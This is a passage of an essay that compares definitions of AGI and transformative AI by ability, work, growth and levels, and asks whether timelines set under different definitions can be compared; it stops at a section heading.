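# What Counts as AGI or Transformative AI: Definitions Across Disciplines, and Whether Their Timelines Can Be Compared

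## What AGI and transformative AI mean, and why their vagueness matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that roughly matches or exceeds human ability across many kinds of tasks. Transformative AI (TAI) is a newer term for AI that would change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI companies name AGI as their goal, governments mention it in their strategies, and forecasters predict when AGI and TAI will arrive. Neither term has an agreed definition, and the definitions in use describe different events that could happen years apart.

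An engineer, an economist and a legislator could each predict "AGI by 2030" and mean different things. The engineer might mean a full mark on a set of cognitive tests like the one that a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. The best model that the team tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 57%, according to Fortune (2026). The economist might mean a measure of output, such as world economic growth of 10% a year, which is one of the proposals in *AGI*, a short survey of definitions by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The legislator wants to know when a law will start to bind, so she might mean a finding by a regulator or a court that some system fits the words of a statute.

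Suppose that by 2030 a model passes everything on the engineer's list, but growth stays close to its old rate because firms are slow to rearrange their work, and no regulator has ruled on anything. The engineer would be right and the other two wrong, although their forecasts had all sounded the same. Alternatively, a handful of specialised systems might lift growth to the economist's figure even though none of them could pass the engineer's tests.

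This vagueness matters because, as Melanie Mitchell (2024) pointed out in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, governments and the largest technology companies were already acting on their beliefs about what AGI would bring, while AI researchers still disputed whether the term had a coherent meaning.

### Where the terms came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a draft for a conference talk. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would make any military standoff between rough equals unstable, because each side would fear being late to rearm. His AGI had to match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need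 a human mind. It had to be able to do jobs such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, but it did not need to be conscious or to resemble a brain. Gubrud also expected AI to develop in unfamiliar forms and to skip past exact equivalence with humans.

AI researchers took no notice. The term entered their field around 2002, when, as Ben Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on broadly capable AI. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. "Strong AI" implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and the book came out under that name in 2005. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's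 paper only later. He liked the term well enough but objected to each word in it, writing, for example, that no real system is fully general and that nobody has a totally clear idea what intelligence is.

The second coinage also gave the term a new meaning. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, an unsigned timeline of some twenty definitions, credits Goertzel and Legg with a version in which AGI has some self-understanding and can learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. They were at least as interested in the machine's ability to learn as in the work it could take over, which had been Gubrud's criterion.

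Professional politics also played some part in the revival of the term AGI. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), Mitchell recalled that computer scientists took it up out of frustration with projects such as the chess machine Deep Blue, which mastered a single task. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, remembered it as a put-down of everyone with narrower aims. According to Mitchell, the term's meaning also changed slowly. Once it was clear that robots would keep struggling to handle objects, common definitions dropped physical work, and AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. AGI forecasts from 2005 and 2025 may therefore be predicting different events.

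Transformative AI has a simpler history. Holden Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as the one preferred by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. A funder cares more about how many people a technology will affect, and how deeply, than about whether machines are conscious, so Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effect, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant the term to be more inclusive than AGI, since a system that enormously sped up a few important sciences could qualify while lacking many human abilities. He also thought AGI would probably be transformative. He gave a more detailed definition too, but conceded that it still left plenty of room for individual judgement.

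### Four questions to ask of a definition

Definitions have multiplied since, but four questions are enough to sort them: what the definition measures, whom the system is compared with, what threshold it must reach, and who decides whether it has reached it.

The measure can be ability (what a system can do in a test), work (which tasks or jobs it can take over) or economic and social effect (what changes once people use it). The timeline of definitions adds a fourth category, "processes", for definitions that require a machine to think in human-like ways, such as Searle's strong AI. Gubrud and Karnofsky deliberately left out such requirements.

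The table applies the four questions to six definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts in 2014, they asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead of AGI because they thought the term AGI would tie their questionnaire to particular groups or opinions. The two money-based definitions come from METR's survey, which traces the profit figure to a press report about OpenAI and Microsoft, and the growth figure to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

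| Definition | What it measures | Against whom or what | Threshold | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI, 1997 | Ability, and use in industry and war | The human brain | Rivals or surpasses it; usable in nearly every operation | Not stated |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Work | Humans | Better at most economically valuable work | Not stated |
| HLMI, 2014 | Work | A typical human | At least as good in most professions | Not stated |
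| AGI as profit | Earnings | No one | $100 billion | Whoever audits the accounts |
| AGI as growth | Economic effect | No one | 10% a year | Statistical offices, for the growth alone |
| TAI, 2016 | Effect on society | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Comparable or larger | Each observer |

Definitions that compare AI with humans can give arrival dates years apart, depending on which humans they use. Müller and Bostrom chose a typical human, while Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels starts from an unskilled person. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI, and the "powerful AI" he described in 2024 has to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Definitions based on AI's effects avoid the problem of choosing a human, but if a statistical office reports growth of 10%, someone else still has to show that AI produced it.

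The column for who decides has the fewest entries. A researcher choosing a long-term goal doesn't need a judge, but a contract, a statute or a bet does, because each treats AGI as a milestone, an event that happens at an identifiable time. Each needs an operationalisation, a rule that turns the general idea into something people can observe and judge met or not met. (Forecasters write such rules into their questions and call them resolution criteria.) Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that two people would probably not agree on the month or even the year of its arrival. If he is right, anyone who makes a payment or a legal duty depend on that arrival has to appoint the judge in advance.

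### Vagueness and ambiguity

Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) described the goal of AGI as ill-defined. This common complaint conflates two separate faults.

"General" is a vague term because it has borderline cases. A chess program is not general and a machine that could do every human job would be, but no particular number of tasks in between marks the change. Google DeepMind's researchers meant their levels of AGI to be practical and empirical, yet Scientific American noted that they did not specify which tasks to test or how many tasks separate a narrow system from a general one.

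An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings, as "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) does. Müller and Bostrom used it for a system that could do most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. Katja Grace and colleagues, who began a series of surveys in 2016, used it for the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Neither meaning is especially vague, but anyone who compares a 2014 HLMI forecast with a 2016 one is comparing answers to different questions.

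Vagueness and ambiguity need different repairs. Stipulating a threshold removes vagueness, though the threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. It does not remove ambiguity and may even hide it, because two exact definitions of the same term produce two exact dates, and a reader who sees only the dates will take them for rival estimates of one event. Vagueness also probably does less damage to forecasts. Two people who share a meaning but disagree about borderline cases will disagree about the date by roughly the time that progress takes to cross the borderline zone, which may be the months or the year that Altman had in mind. When the meanings themselves differ, the gap has no such limit.

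Readers can misread even a carefully worded definition. Luke Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* reports that most people who came across his organisation's definition misunderstood it. He partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a similar-sounding phrase that usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the scale he and his colleagues meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than that from the Black Death, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions. His "most people" is an impression from the organisation's experience, not a survey result. It is still plausible that readers applied their own sense of "industrial revolution", since the definition did not indicate that a different one was intended.

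### Whether loose terms help or hinder

Sociologists of technology use the term "interpretive flexibility" to describe how different groups can understand the same object or term differently, and they do not assume that this results in confusion. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) illustrates the idea with the high-wheeled bicycle. Some people saw it as a "macho machine", while others saw it as an "unsafe machine" because it easily threw riders over the handlebars. The first view led to designs with even higher front wheels, and the second to lower wheels and saddles set further back.

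People who argue about AGI often have no example that they all accept, whereas bicycle makers and their critics could at least point to the same machine. The flexibility is therefore in the meaning of the term "AGI" itself.

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer use the term "boundary object" for something that several groups share, which lets them cooperate without full agreement. Its meaning is loose when the groups use it together but precise within each group. AGI would be a boundary object if a company and its investor could both commit to "building AGI" while the engineers used one exact definition and the accountants another.

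Two claims are incommensurable when there is no common measure or neutral language for comparing them. The word comes from geometry, where no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn made it famous by applying it to rival scientific theories. Forecasts of AGI would be incommensurable if a date under one definition carried no information about the date under another.

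One answer these ideas suggest is that loose terms help, because engineers, economists, lawyers and officials can fund research, sign agreements and open talks without first agreeing on a definition, which they may never do. The rival answer is that loose terms lead these groups to misunderstand each other, because the shared word hides their disagreement until money, a legal duty or a forecast depends on it. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, was pessimistic about lawmaking, telling Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the definitions of AGI was "simply impossible".

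To show that groups cooperate under a shared but vague term, we would need examples of groups that defined it differently, acted together under it anyway, and made it exact when they had to. Peaceful coexistence is weak evidence, because groups that never have to decide anything together would get along even if they were talking past each other. Evidence that they are talking past each other would include contracts that the parties had to rewrite because nobody could say when AGI had arrived, and laws whose scope nobody could state. It would also include disputes in which people agreed on all the facts about a system, disagreed about whether it was AGI, and could name no further fact that would change their minds.

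Forecasts under two definitions can be compared if someone can state a bridge between them, meaning a logical or probabilistic relation that converts a forecast under one definition into a forecast under the other. "If a model passes the engineer's tests, there is an even chance of 10% growth within five years" would be a bridge, though somebody would have to defend the numbers. A gap between the two dates proves little by itself, because a harder milestone should come later. If forecasters' answers respect relations of this kind, their forecasts can be converted with arithmetic despite the variety of definitions. But the conversion has no reliable basis if the same people give a later date to an easy milestone than to a hard one that includes it, or if their dates shift by decades when only the wording changes.

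## Economic definitions: faster growth and work taken over by machines

Several steps separate a model passing tests from an economy growing by 10% a year. First, AI becomes able to do certain tasks. Employers then hand those tasks over to it, and some workers lose their jobs or move to different ones. If the same people and machines can now produce more, output rises. Lasting faster growth is a further step, because output can jump once and then return to growing at its old pace.

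Economic definitions of AGI and transformative AI (TAI) fall at different points on this chain. The definition in OpenAI's charter is near the start, since it requires systems to be better than people at most paid work, whether or not anyone uses them for it. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, is one step further along and defined TAI as AI that transforms society by replacing humans for at least half of economically useful work. Satya Nadella's figure of 10% growth is at the far end, as are the even higher growth rates that researchers at Open Philanthropy used to define TAI.

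The steps don't have to happen in this order. A hospital might keep its doctors even though a machine diagnoses better. A phone company might replace its call-centre staff with a system that customers like less but that costs a tenth as much. If enough employers behaved like the phone company, AI would reach the survey's milestone before OpenAI's, and might never reach OpenAI's.

### OpenAI's definition, word by word

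In June 2026, OpenAI's website still had the 2018 charter's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 gave AGI less weight than the charter had. In *Our principles*, however, OpenAI still looks forward to working with "other AGI efforts" on safety problems.

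Almost every word of the definition has a lenient reading, under which AGI comes early, and a strict one.

| Words | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| highly autonomous | Works alone for an hour on a clear brief | Runs a project for months and decides what to do next |
| systems | Many specialised programs, counted together | One system that can do all the work |
| outperform | Better results at any price | Better, faster and cheaper |
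| humans | The typical worker | The best specialists, with AI tools of their own |
| most | Just over half of all tasks | A large majority of all wages |
| economically valuable | Whatever employers paid people for in 2018 | Whatever they still pay people for once AI is cheap |
| work | Anything done at a computer | All work, including physical work |

In OpenAI's definition, "most" applies to the work. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* applied it to people instead, restating the milestone as systems that "outperform most humans at economically valuable work", and then asked what "most people" means. That is a different milestone, because a program could beat most people at bookkeeping and still do only a small share of the economy's work. The column also asked whether anyone can measure performance at work without putting a system to work, and how to value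 jobs whose economic contribution is hard to determine. Those questions do apply to OpenAI's definition.

A definition that only requires machines to outperform humans leaves out cost. If a system read scans better than any radiologist but cost ten times as much, it would outperform humans, yet a hospital would have little reason to buy it. The definition of HLMI that Grace and colleagues used in their surveys avoids this by requiring machines to be cheaper as well as better.

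The phrase "economically valuable" also causes a problem, because AI changes which work is valuable. Suppose AI takes over translation and the price of a translated page falls almost to zero. Translation then makes up a tiny share of spending, and the work AI can't do makes up a larger share. On the strict reading, AI could take over one occupation after another without ever doing "most" of the work that is still valuable.

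One solution is to define the work as it stood on a particular date. Karnofsky did this in the more detailed of his two 2016 definitions of TAI, which AI could meet in any of three ways. First, it could be able to do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that later gets the main credit for a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. Second, it could be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives such a transition itself. Third, it could be able to do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or accounted for more than half of world wages.

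That last condition settles two of the questions OpenAI left open, the date and the price. It also tests ability, although the definition was supposed to be about effects, since Karnofsky wrote "capable of performing" and did not require anyone to lose a job. He acknowledged that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, though he thought AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too.

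METR narrows other parts of the wording. For its own purposes, it uses AGI to mean AI that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work" as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects lasting months. This specifies which humans the AI is compared with, what kind of work it does and how much autonomy it needs. It leaves "vast majority" undefined, and "automates" leaves it somewhat unclear whether the AI has to be in use.

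### The same AI counted four ways

A numerical example shows how much the unit of counting matters. An imaginary accountancy firm has work that divides into 100 tasks. Seventy are routine, such as entering data and scheduling. Each takes 400 hours a year at $25 an hour, so it costs $10,000 in wages. Each of the other thirty, such as negotiating with clients and signing off accounts, takes 500 hours a year at $100 an hour and costs $50,000. The firm has about two dozen staff, who all do some tasks of both kinds.

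Now suppose AI becomes better than the staff at all seventy routine tasks and at none of the others. It then outperforms humans at 70% of the firm's tasks, which take up 65% of its working hours. But those tasks account for only 32% of the wage bill ($700,000 of $2.2 million), and AI can't do any one person's whole job.

If the whole economy looked like this firm, AI could meet OpenAI's definition when measured by tasks or hours but not when measured by wages or jobs, even though people using either measure would agree on every fact about the AI.

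Tasks are probably the worst of the four units because their number depends on how finely the work is divided. If a consultant split each of the thirty harder tasks into five, AI's share would drop from 70 in 100 to 70 in 220 without any change in the AI. Wages don't have this problem, but they change when AI arrives, which is why Karnofsky's fixed date is useful. Counting whole jobs is the strictest approach in this example, but it is slightly misleading because the firm could reorganise. It might give all the remaining work to nine people and let the others go, even though AI couldn't have replaced any one of them as their jobs stood.

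### Two tests made from paid work

Researchers have tried to measure whether AI can "outperform humans at work" by giving it the kind of work that people get paid for. Two such tests appeared in 2025: GDPval, from OpenAI, and the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI.

For GDPval, experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as producing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Their occupations come from the largest sectors of the US economy. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which, and the AI succeeds if it wins or ties. The Remote Labor Index consists of whole projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, in fields such as design, architecture and animation. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators decide whether a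 reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

The first results looked contradictory. The best models at the time, long since replaced, came close to matching professionals on GDPval but failed nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Both results can be true of the same AI. One reason is that longer projects give it more chances to fail. If an AI does each step acceptably 95% of the time, and one bad step spoils the whole project, it will complete a project of 20 independent steps only 36% of the time. With a 90% success rate per step, that falls to 12%. Another reason is that an AI's ability varies with the kind of work. A model that writes excellent documents may be unable to produce a usable animation or building plan. The results also depend on how the work is scored. An expert choosing between two reports may prefer the AI's even if both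 contain a mistake that a paying client would not accept.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index measure different halves of OpenAI's definition. GDPval is a better guide to "most economically valuable", because its designers chose occupations by their weight in the economy, whereas the online freelancing sampled by the Remote Labor Index is a small and unusual part of it. The Remote Labor Index is a better guide to "highly autonomous", because the AI gets whole projects that nobody has first divided into manageable pieces. Neither test records whether an employer would hand over the work, so despite their names both belong at the ability end of the chain.

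### From work to output

A simple model gives a rough upper bound on how much output would rise if AI took over a given share of work. It assumes that every product needs a fixed mix of tasks, that AI does a share *s* of them for free, and that everyone who used to do those tasks moves to the rest. Each product then needs only 1 − *s* of the labour it used to, so the same workforce can make 1/(1 − *s*) times as much.

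If AI takes over half the work, output doubles. At 90% it rises tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold. AI doing "most" work could therefore mean that output has doubled or that it has grown a hundredfold. The last tasks matter far more than the first, because going from 90% to 99% multiplies output by ten, as much as the first 90% did.

These are jumps in the level of output, so converting them into growth rates requires assuming how long they take. A doubling spread over ten years adds about 7% a year to ordinary growth of 3%, for a total of roughly 10%, the same as Nadella's figure. After the ten years, growth returns to 3%. For growth of 30% a year over the same decade, AI would have to take over about 90% of the work. The 2019 survey's threshold of half of all work might therefore just meet Nadella's figure temporarily, but would fall far short of Open Philanthropy's numbers. These estimates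 rest on generous assumptions, including that displaced workers find other work. If they found none, output in this model would not rise at all.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. He multiplied the share of output that AI would affect by the average cost saving on the affected tasks. For example, if AI affected 5% of output and saved 13% of the cost there, the gain would be 0.65%. The effect on GDP would be somewhat larger because firms would also invest more. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, give Acemoglu's forecast as less than 2% of US GDP over the decade and contrast it with other people's forecasts of more than 30% growth every year.

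Acemoglu's multiplication is a good approximation when AI does little of the work. If AI takes over 5% of the work for free, his rule gives a gain of 5%, and the formula above gives 5.3%. At 90%, the rule gives 90% and the formula gives 900%. I think the disagreement is therefore more about how much work AI will take over, and how soon, than about economic theory. Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of the tools people were using at the time, so his figure is now best treated as a historical estimate of what that generation of AI could add to the economy.

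### Machines as full substitutes for workers

Economists who model AGI usually take the far end of this scale and assume that machines can do every task. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains that in standard growth models, which don't make this assumption, each new machine adds less than the one before because the number of workers is fixed and eventually they are all fully occupied. Investment alone therefore can't sustain growth in these models.

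A machine that can do any job is a worker as well as a machine, so it doesn't need a free pair of hands. Doubling the number of machines doubles output, even if the human population stays the same. In the usual accounting, the stock of capital grows each year by whatever part of output people reinvest, minus wear and tear. If output is proportional to capital, the growth rate of the whole economy is then

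growth = *i* × (*Y*/*K*) − *d*

where *i* is the share of output reinvested, *Y*/*K* is how much a dollar's worth of capital produces in a year, and *d* is the rate at which capital wears out. Suppose that people reinvest 25% of output and that 5% of capital wears out each year. For growth of 10%, $100 of machines would have to produce $60 of output a year. For 30%, they would have to produce $140. AGI in the economists' sense could therefore exist without explosive growth, if the machines were expensive enough.

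Research adds a second feedback loop, which Davidson considers the main reason to take very fast growth seriously. For most of history, he argues, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady since about 1900. AI that could do research would close the loop again, because higher output would pay for more AI systems, which would have more ideas. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) builds on this analysis and also expects AI to revive the increasing returns behind past accelerations in growth.

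The models reach full substitution in different ways. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do more complex ones as computing power grows. AGI arrives when machines can do every task, and wages then collapse. But if there is a long enough tail of ever more complex tasks, wages can keep rising for a long time or even indefinitely. Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), separates work that growth depends on from work that is desirable but not essential to growth. With enough computing power, machines take over all the essential work, while people may keep doing some of the rest. Their wages can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them.

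In Restrepo's model, people still have jobs after AGI arrives, so unemployment is a poor test for AGI in his sense. The more important point for comparing definitions is that these economists mean *all* tasks, while OpenAI wrote "most". An engineer who applies an economic model's prediction of explosive growth to AGI as OpenAI defines it overlooks the step from most tasks to all, where the largest gains are.

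### Growth rates as the test

Karnofsky put no number on his comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but his colleague Ajeya Cotra did in a 2020 draft report on when TAI would arrive. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she explained that TAI in her sense makes the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Davidson gives her threshold as 20–30% a year and reserves "explosive growth" for growth above 30%.

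The doubling time at a growth rate *g* is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), which makes these figures easier to picture.

| Annual growth | Time to double | Size after ten years | Who uses the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times | Davidson, for the world since 1900 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | Nadella |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times | Cotra, as the lower end of her range |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | Davidson, for explosive growth |

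The choice of a tenfold increase has some historical basis. In the data that Davidson used, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so a rise to 30% would be another tenfold step. But each of the earlier steps took centuries or millennia, and the data don't show why growth must rise tenfold, rather than fivefold or twentyfold, for a change to be "comparable to the industrial revolution".

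Cotra liked the definition because it avoided arguments over whether TAI would be one program or many, and whether it could love. Filan suggested that ignoring what the AI looks like might make it unclear what she was forecasting, and she agreed that this was a drawback. Her forecast used a more concrete proxy, the date when someone could afford the computation to train a single model that would cause the transition if copies of it were used everywhere. She said TAI could come sooner if a collection of specialised models caused the transition together, or later if developers had enough computation but not enough data.

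Cotra defined her milestone by growth but dated it by the cost of a training run. Open Philanthropy had earlier estimated at least a 10% chance of TAI by 2036, and Muehlhauser explained in a footnote that the organisation didn't necessarily expect the full impact by then, only a decent chance that it would be more or less "locked in". A reader who took either forecast as a date for 30% growth would expect that growth too soon, because both forecasts are for earlier steps towards it.

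Cotra also thought that a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a human overall. If AGI means matching people at everything, then on her view it could come after TAI.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that people were using "transformative" for changes of very different sizes. They proposed three levels, all involving change that is irreversible in practice. "Narrowly transformative" AI would change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative AI" would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and a key sign of it would be a broad rise in productivity. "Radically transformative" AI would bring change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, visible in measures of human progress and well-being.

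The distinctions are sensible, but the labels added to the confusion. Karnofsky's TAI is *radically* transformative in this scheme, and he would have considered Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's TAI too small a change to qualify. Two forecasters can now both cite a published definition of "transformative AI" when one means a change on the scale of electricity and the other means one on the scale of the whole industrial revolution. The scheme also defines each grade by AI's *potential* to cause the change, which makes sense for planning because governments want to prepare before the event. However, this removes the main attraction of defining AI by its effects, because nobody can measure potential the way a statistical office measures growth. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought it plausible that the AI of their time, if more widely used, could already be narrowly transformative.

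Nadella used growth for a different purpose, to play down announcements by AI companies, including his own. In a February 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Satya Nadella*, he dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said that the real benchmark was the world growing at 10%. METR lists this among definitions of AGI, although he was offering it as a replacement for the concept. He was also less precise about the figures than later quotations suggest. Talking about growth comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, he mentioned 10%, then 7%, then 5% after inflation for the developed world. A world economy growing at 5% would take about twice as long to double as one growing at 10%, so it is unclear what would meet his test.

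Patel asked Nadella why Microsoft was investing $80 billion and not $800 billion, if 10% growth in a world economy of about $100 trillion would be worth an extra $10 trillion a year. Nadella replied that supply and demand have to match at some point, and that he watched what customers were paying for. A growth test suits Nadella because he has to sell computing power to ordinary businesses and cares whether it makes them more productive.

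Under any growth test, evidence about economic growth can, oddly, rule out TAI regardless of what machines can do. Davidson gave this as his reason for writing the report. If economists had strong grounds for expecting growth of about 3% until 2100, that would rule out TAI in Cotra's sense this century, but not AGI in OpenAI's sense.

### Whether the growth would come

Economists have mostly expected ordinary growth. In the most comprehensive survey of long-run forecasts that Davidson could find, the experts' average estimate of economic growth per person until 2100 was 2.1% a year, and every one of them thought it 90% likely that the rate would stay below 5%. Davidson didn't find this decisive, because nobody had asked the respondents about AI or told them about the long acceleration in growth before 1900, and they didn't consider themselves leading experts on the subject.

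The objection about bottlenecks bears most directly on definitions. In the simple model above, if AI does 90% of all work and never learns the rest, output can rise at most tenfold, however good the AI becomes at its 90%, because people still have to do the remaining work. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* describes constraints that could limit growth and leave plenty of paid work for humans however sophisticated the technology gets. *Explosive growth from AI automation* considers regulation as another obstacle, since laws can keep a capable system out of a job.

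Companies are also slow to change. When Patel asked whether deployment would be a bottleneck even after AI agents could do remote work, Nadella expected it to be "a real challenge", because firms would have to change how they operate. He compared this to the change in sales forecasting. Before the personal computer, a multinational sent faxes around and somebody copied the numbers into memos. Email and spreadsheets helped only once people had reorganised the whole procedure.

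Replies to the bottleneck argument have become more quantitative. Potlogea and Ho, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in June 2025, reported that growth in their GATE model surged more easily than they had expected. They had built the model to bring economists and AI practitioners closer together. The result makes it harder to claim that explosive growth needs exotic assumptions, but it depends on what the model's builders assumed about automation, and those assumptions are contested.

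Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) make this dependence explicit in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. Their model takes a path for the share of cognitive work that AI does and converts it into paths for GDP, wages and unemployment. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP grows by 15% a year. Both scenarios use the same economic model, so nearly all of the difference comes from what AI can do and how widely people use it. The scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts, and Anthropic sells AI, but the model does connect a definition based on work to one based on growth, and critics can challenge each of its numbers separately.

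It also shows how little agreement there is about the most extreme outcomes. Jones and colleagues call the effects in their extreme scenario "transformative". Growth of 15% would comfortably pass Nadella's test but fail Cotra's. AI in that scenario would still not be doing most cognitive work, let alone most work of all kinds, so such a world might not have AGI by OpenAI's definition.

The reverse, a radical change without explosive growth, is at least as plausible. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that keeping even a frontier economy growing at 3% is extremely hard, so much higher rates are hard to believe. Yet the essay also predicts an "intelligence explosion", faster science and a radically different future. If it is right, people could live through a change they would readily compare to the industrial revolution while measured growth never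 came near 20%.

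## Capability definitions: levels, scores and tests of general ability

AI researchers usually define AGI by what a system can do in tests, regardless of its later economic effects. Nobody can test everything, so anyone who writes a capability definition has to choose a set of tasks, a group of people to compare the AI with, and a rule for turning many uneven results into a verdict.

### Google DeepMind's levels

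Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", went through nine earlier ways of defining AGI and drew up six principles for a better one:

- A definition should cover what a system can do and ignore how it does it. AGI therefore doesn't have to be conscious or think like a person.
- It should measure both generality (how many kinds of task) and performance (how well). Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI because they could attempt so many things. Morris and colleagues replied that a system whose code or maths is unreliable isn't there yet.
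- It should require cognitive tasks but not physical ones. The cognitive tasks include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
- A demonstration should be enough, even if nobody deploys the system.
- The tasks should be ones that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score automatically.
- It should describe stages on the way to AGI, much as the car industry has levels of driving automation, and not just a finish line.

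The fourth principle rules out every definition based on growth or profit. The last principle led to a grid with performance on one axis and generality (narrow or general) on the other.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Online crowds of human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
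| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

To get a general rating at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of 2023 could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. These ratings were estimates because no agreed test existed to check them against.

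The grid also allows a rough comparison between definitions. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Level 1, many older definitions at Level 2 and the one in OpenAI's charter at Level 4. If they are right, a forecaster should expect AGI as OpenAI defines it no earlier than AGI under those older definitions. The grid can't show how much later to expect it, because nobody knows how long AI will take to get from the 50th percentile to the 99th. The charter's placement is also debatable, because a lenient reading of "outperform humans" is beating a typical worker, which is closer to Level 2.

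Level 2 is harder to reach than it sounds because the AI is compared with "skilled adults". On a translation task, that means only people who know both languages, and on a coding task, only people who can code. A good accountant would fail most such tests outside accountancy. If the tasks include many specialised skills, no human would meet the standard for Competent AGI.

A separate scale for autonomy runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent that works on its own. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people can still choose less of it. A driving instructor might want a car with no automation even when cars can drive themselves. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by both ability and autonomy, requiring it to be "highly autonomous". If a system could do nearly everything but its owners approved each step, it could be an Exceptional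 AGI on Google DeepMind's grid but arguably not AGI under the charter.

Morris and colleagues didn't propose a benchmark, because they thought developing one was too complex and needed people from many organisations and disciplines. The gaps that Scientific American noticed were therefore deliberate. Morris and colleagues also left open whether any tasks are compulsory, and their wording varies on how many a system must pass. A Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on "most" cognitive tasks, but elsewhere they expect the required share to be very high, though probably not 100%. An AI that managed 60% of the tasks would meet the first requirement but not the second.

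They were clearer about how to settle arguments over whether a system has reached a level. A critic has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, while confirming that the system has reached the level takes a broad benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks. At least until that benchmark exists, it is easier to disprove a claim of AGI than to confirm it.

### A score built on human intelligence tests

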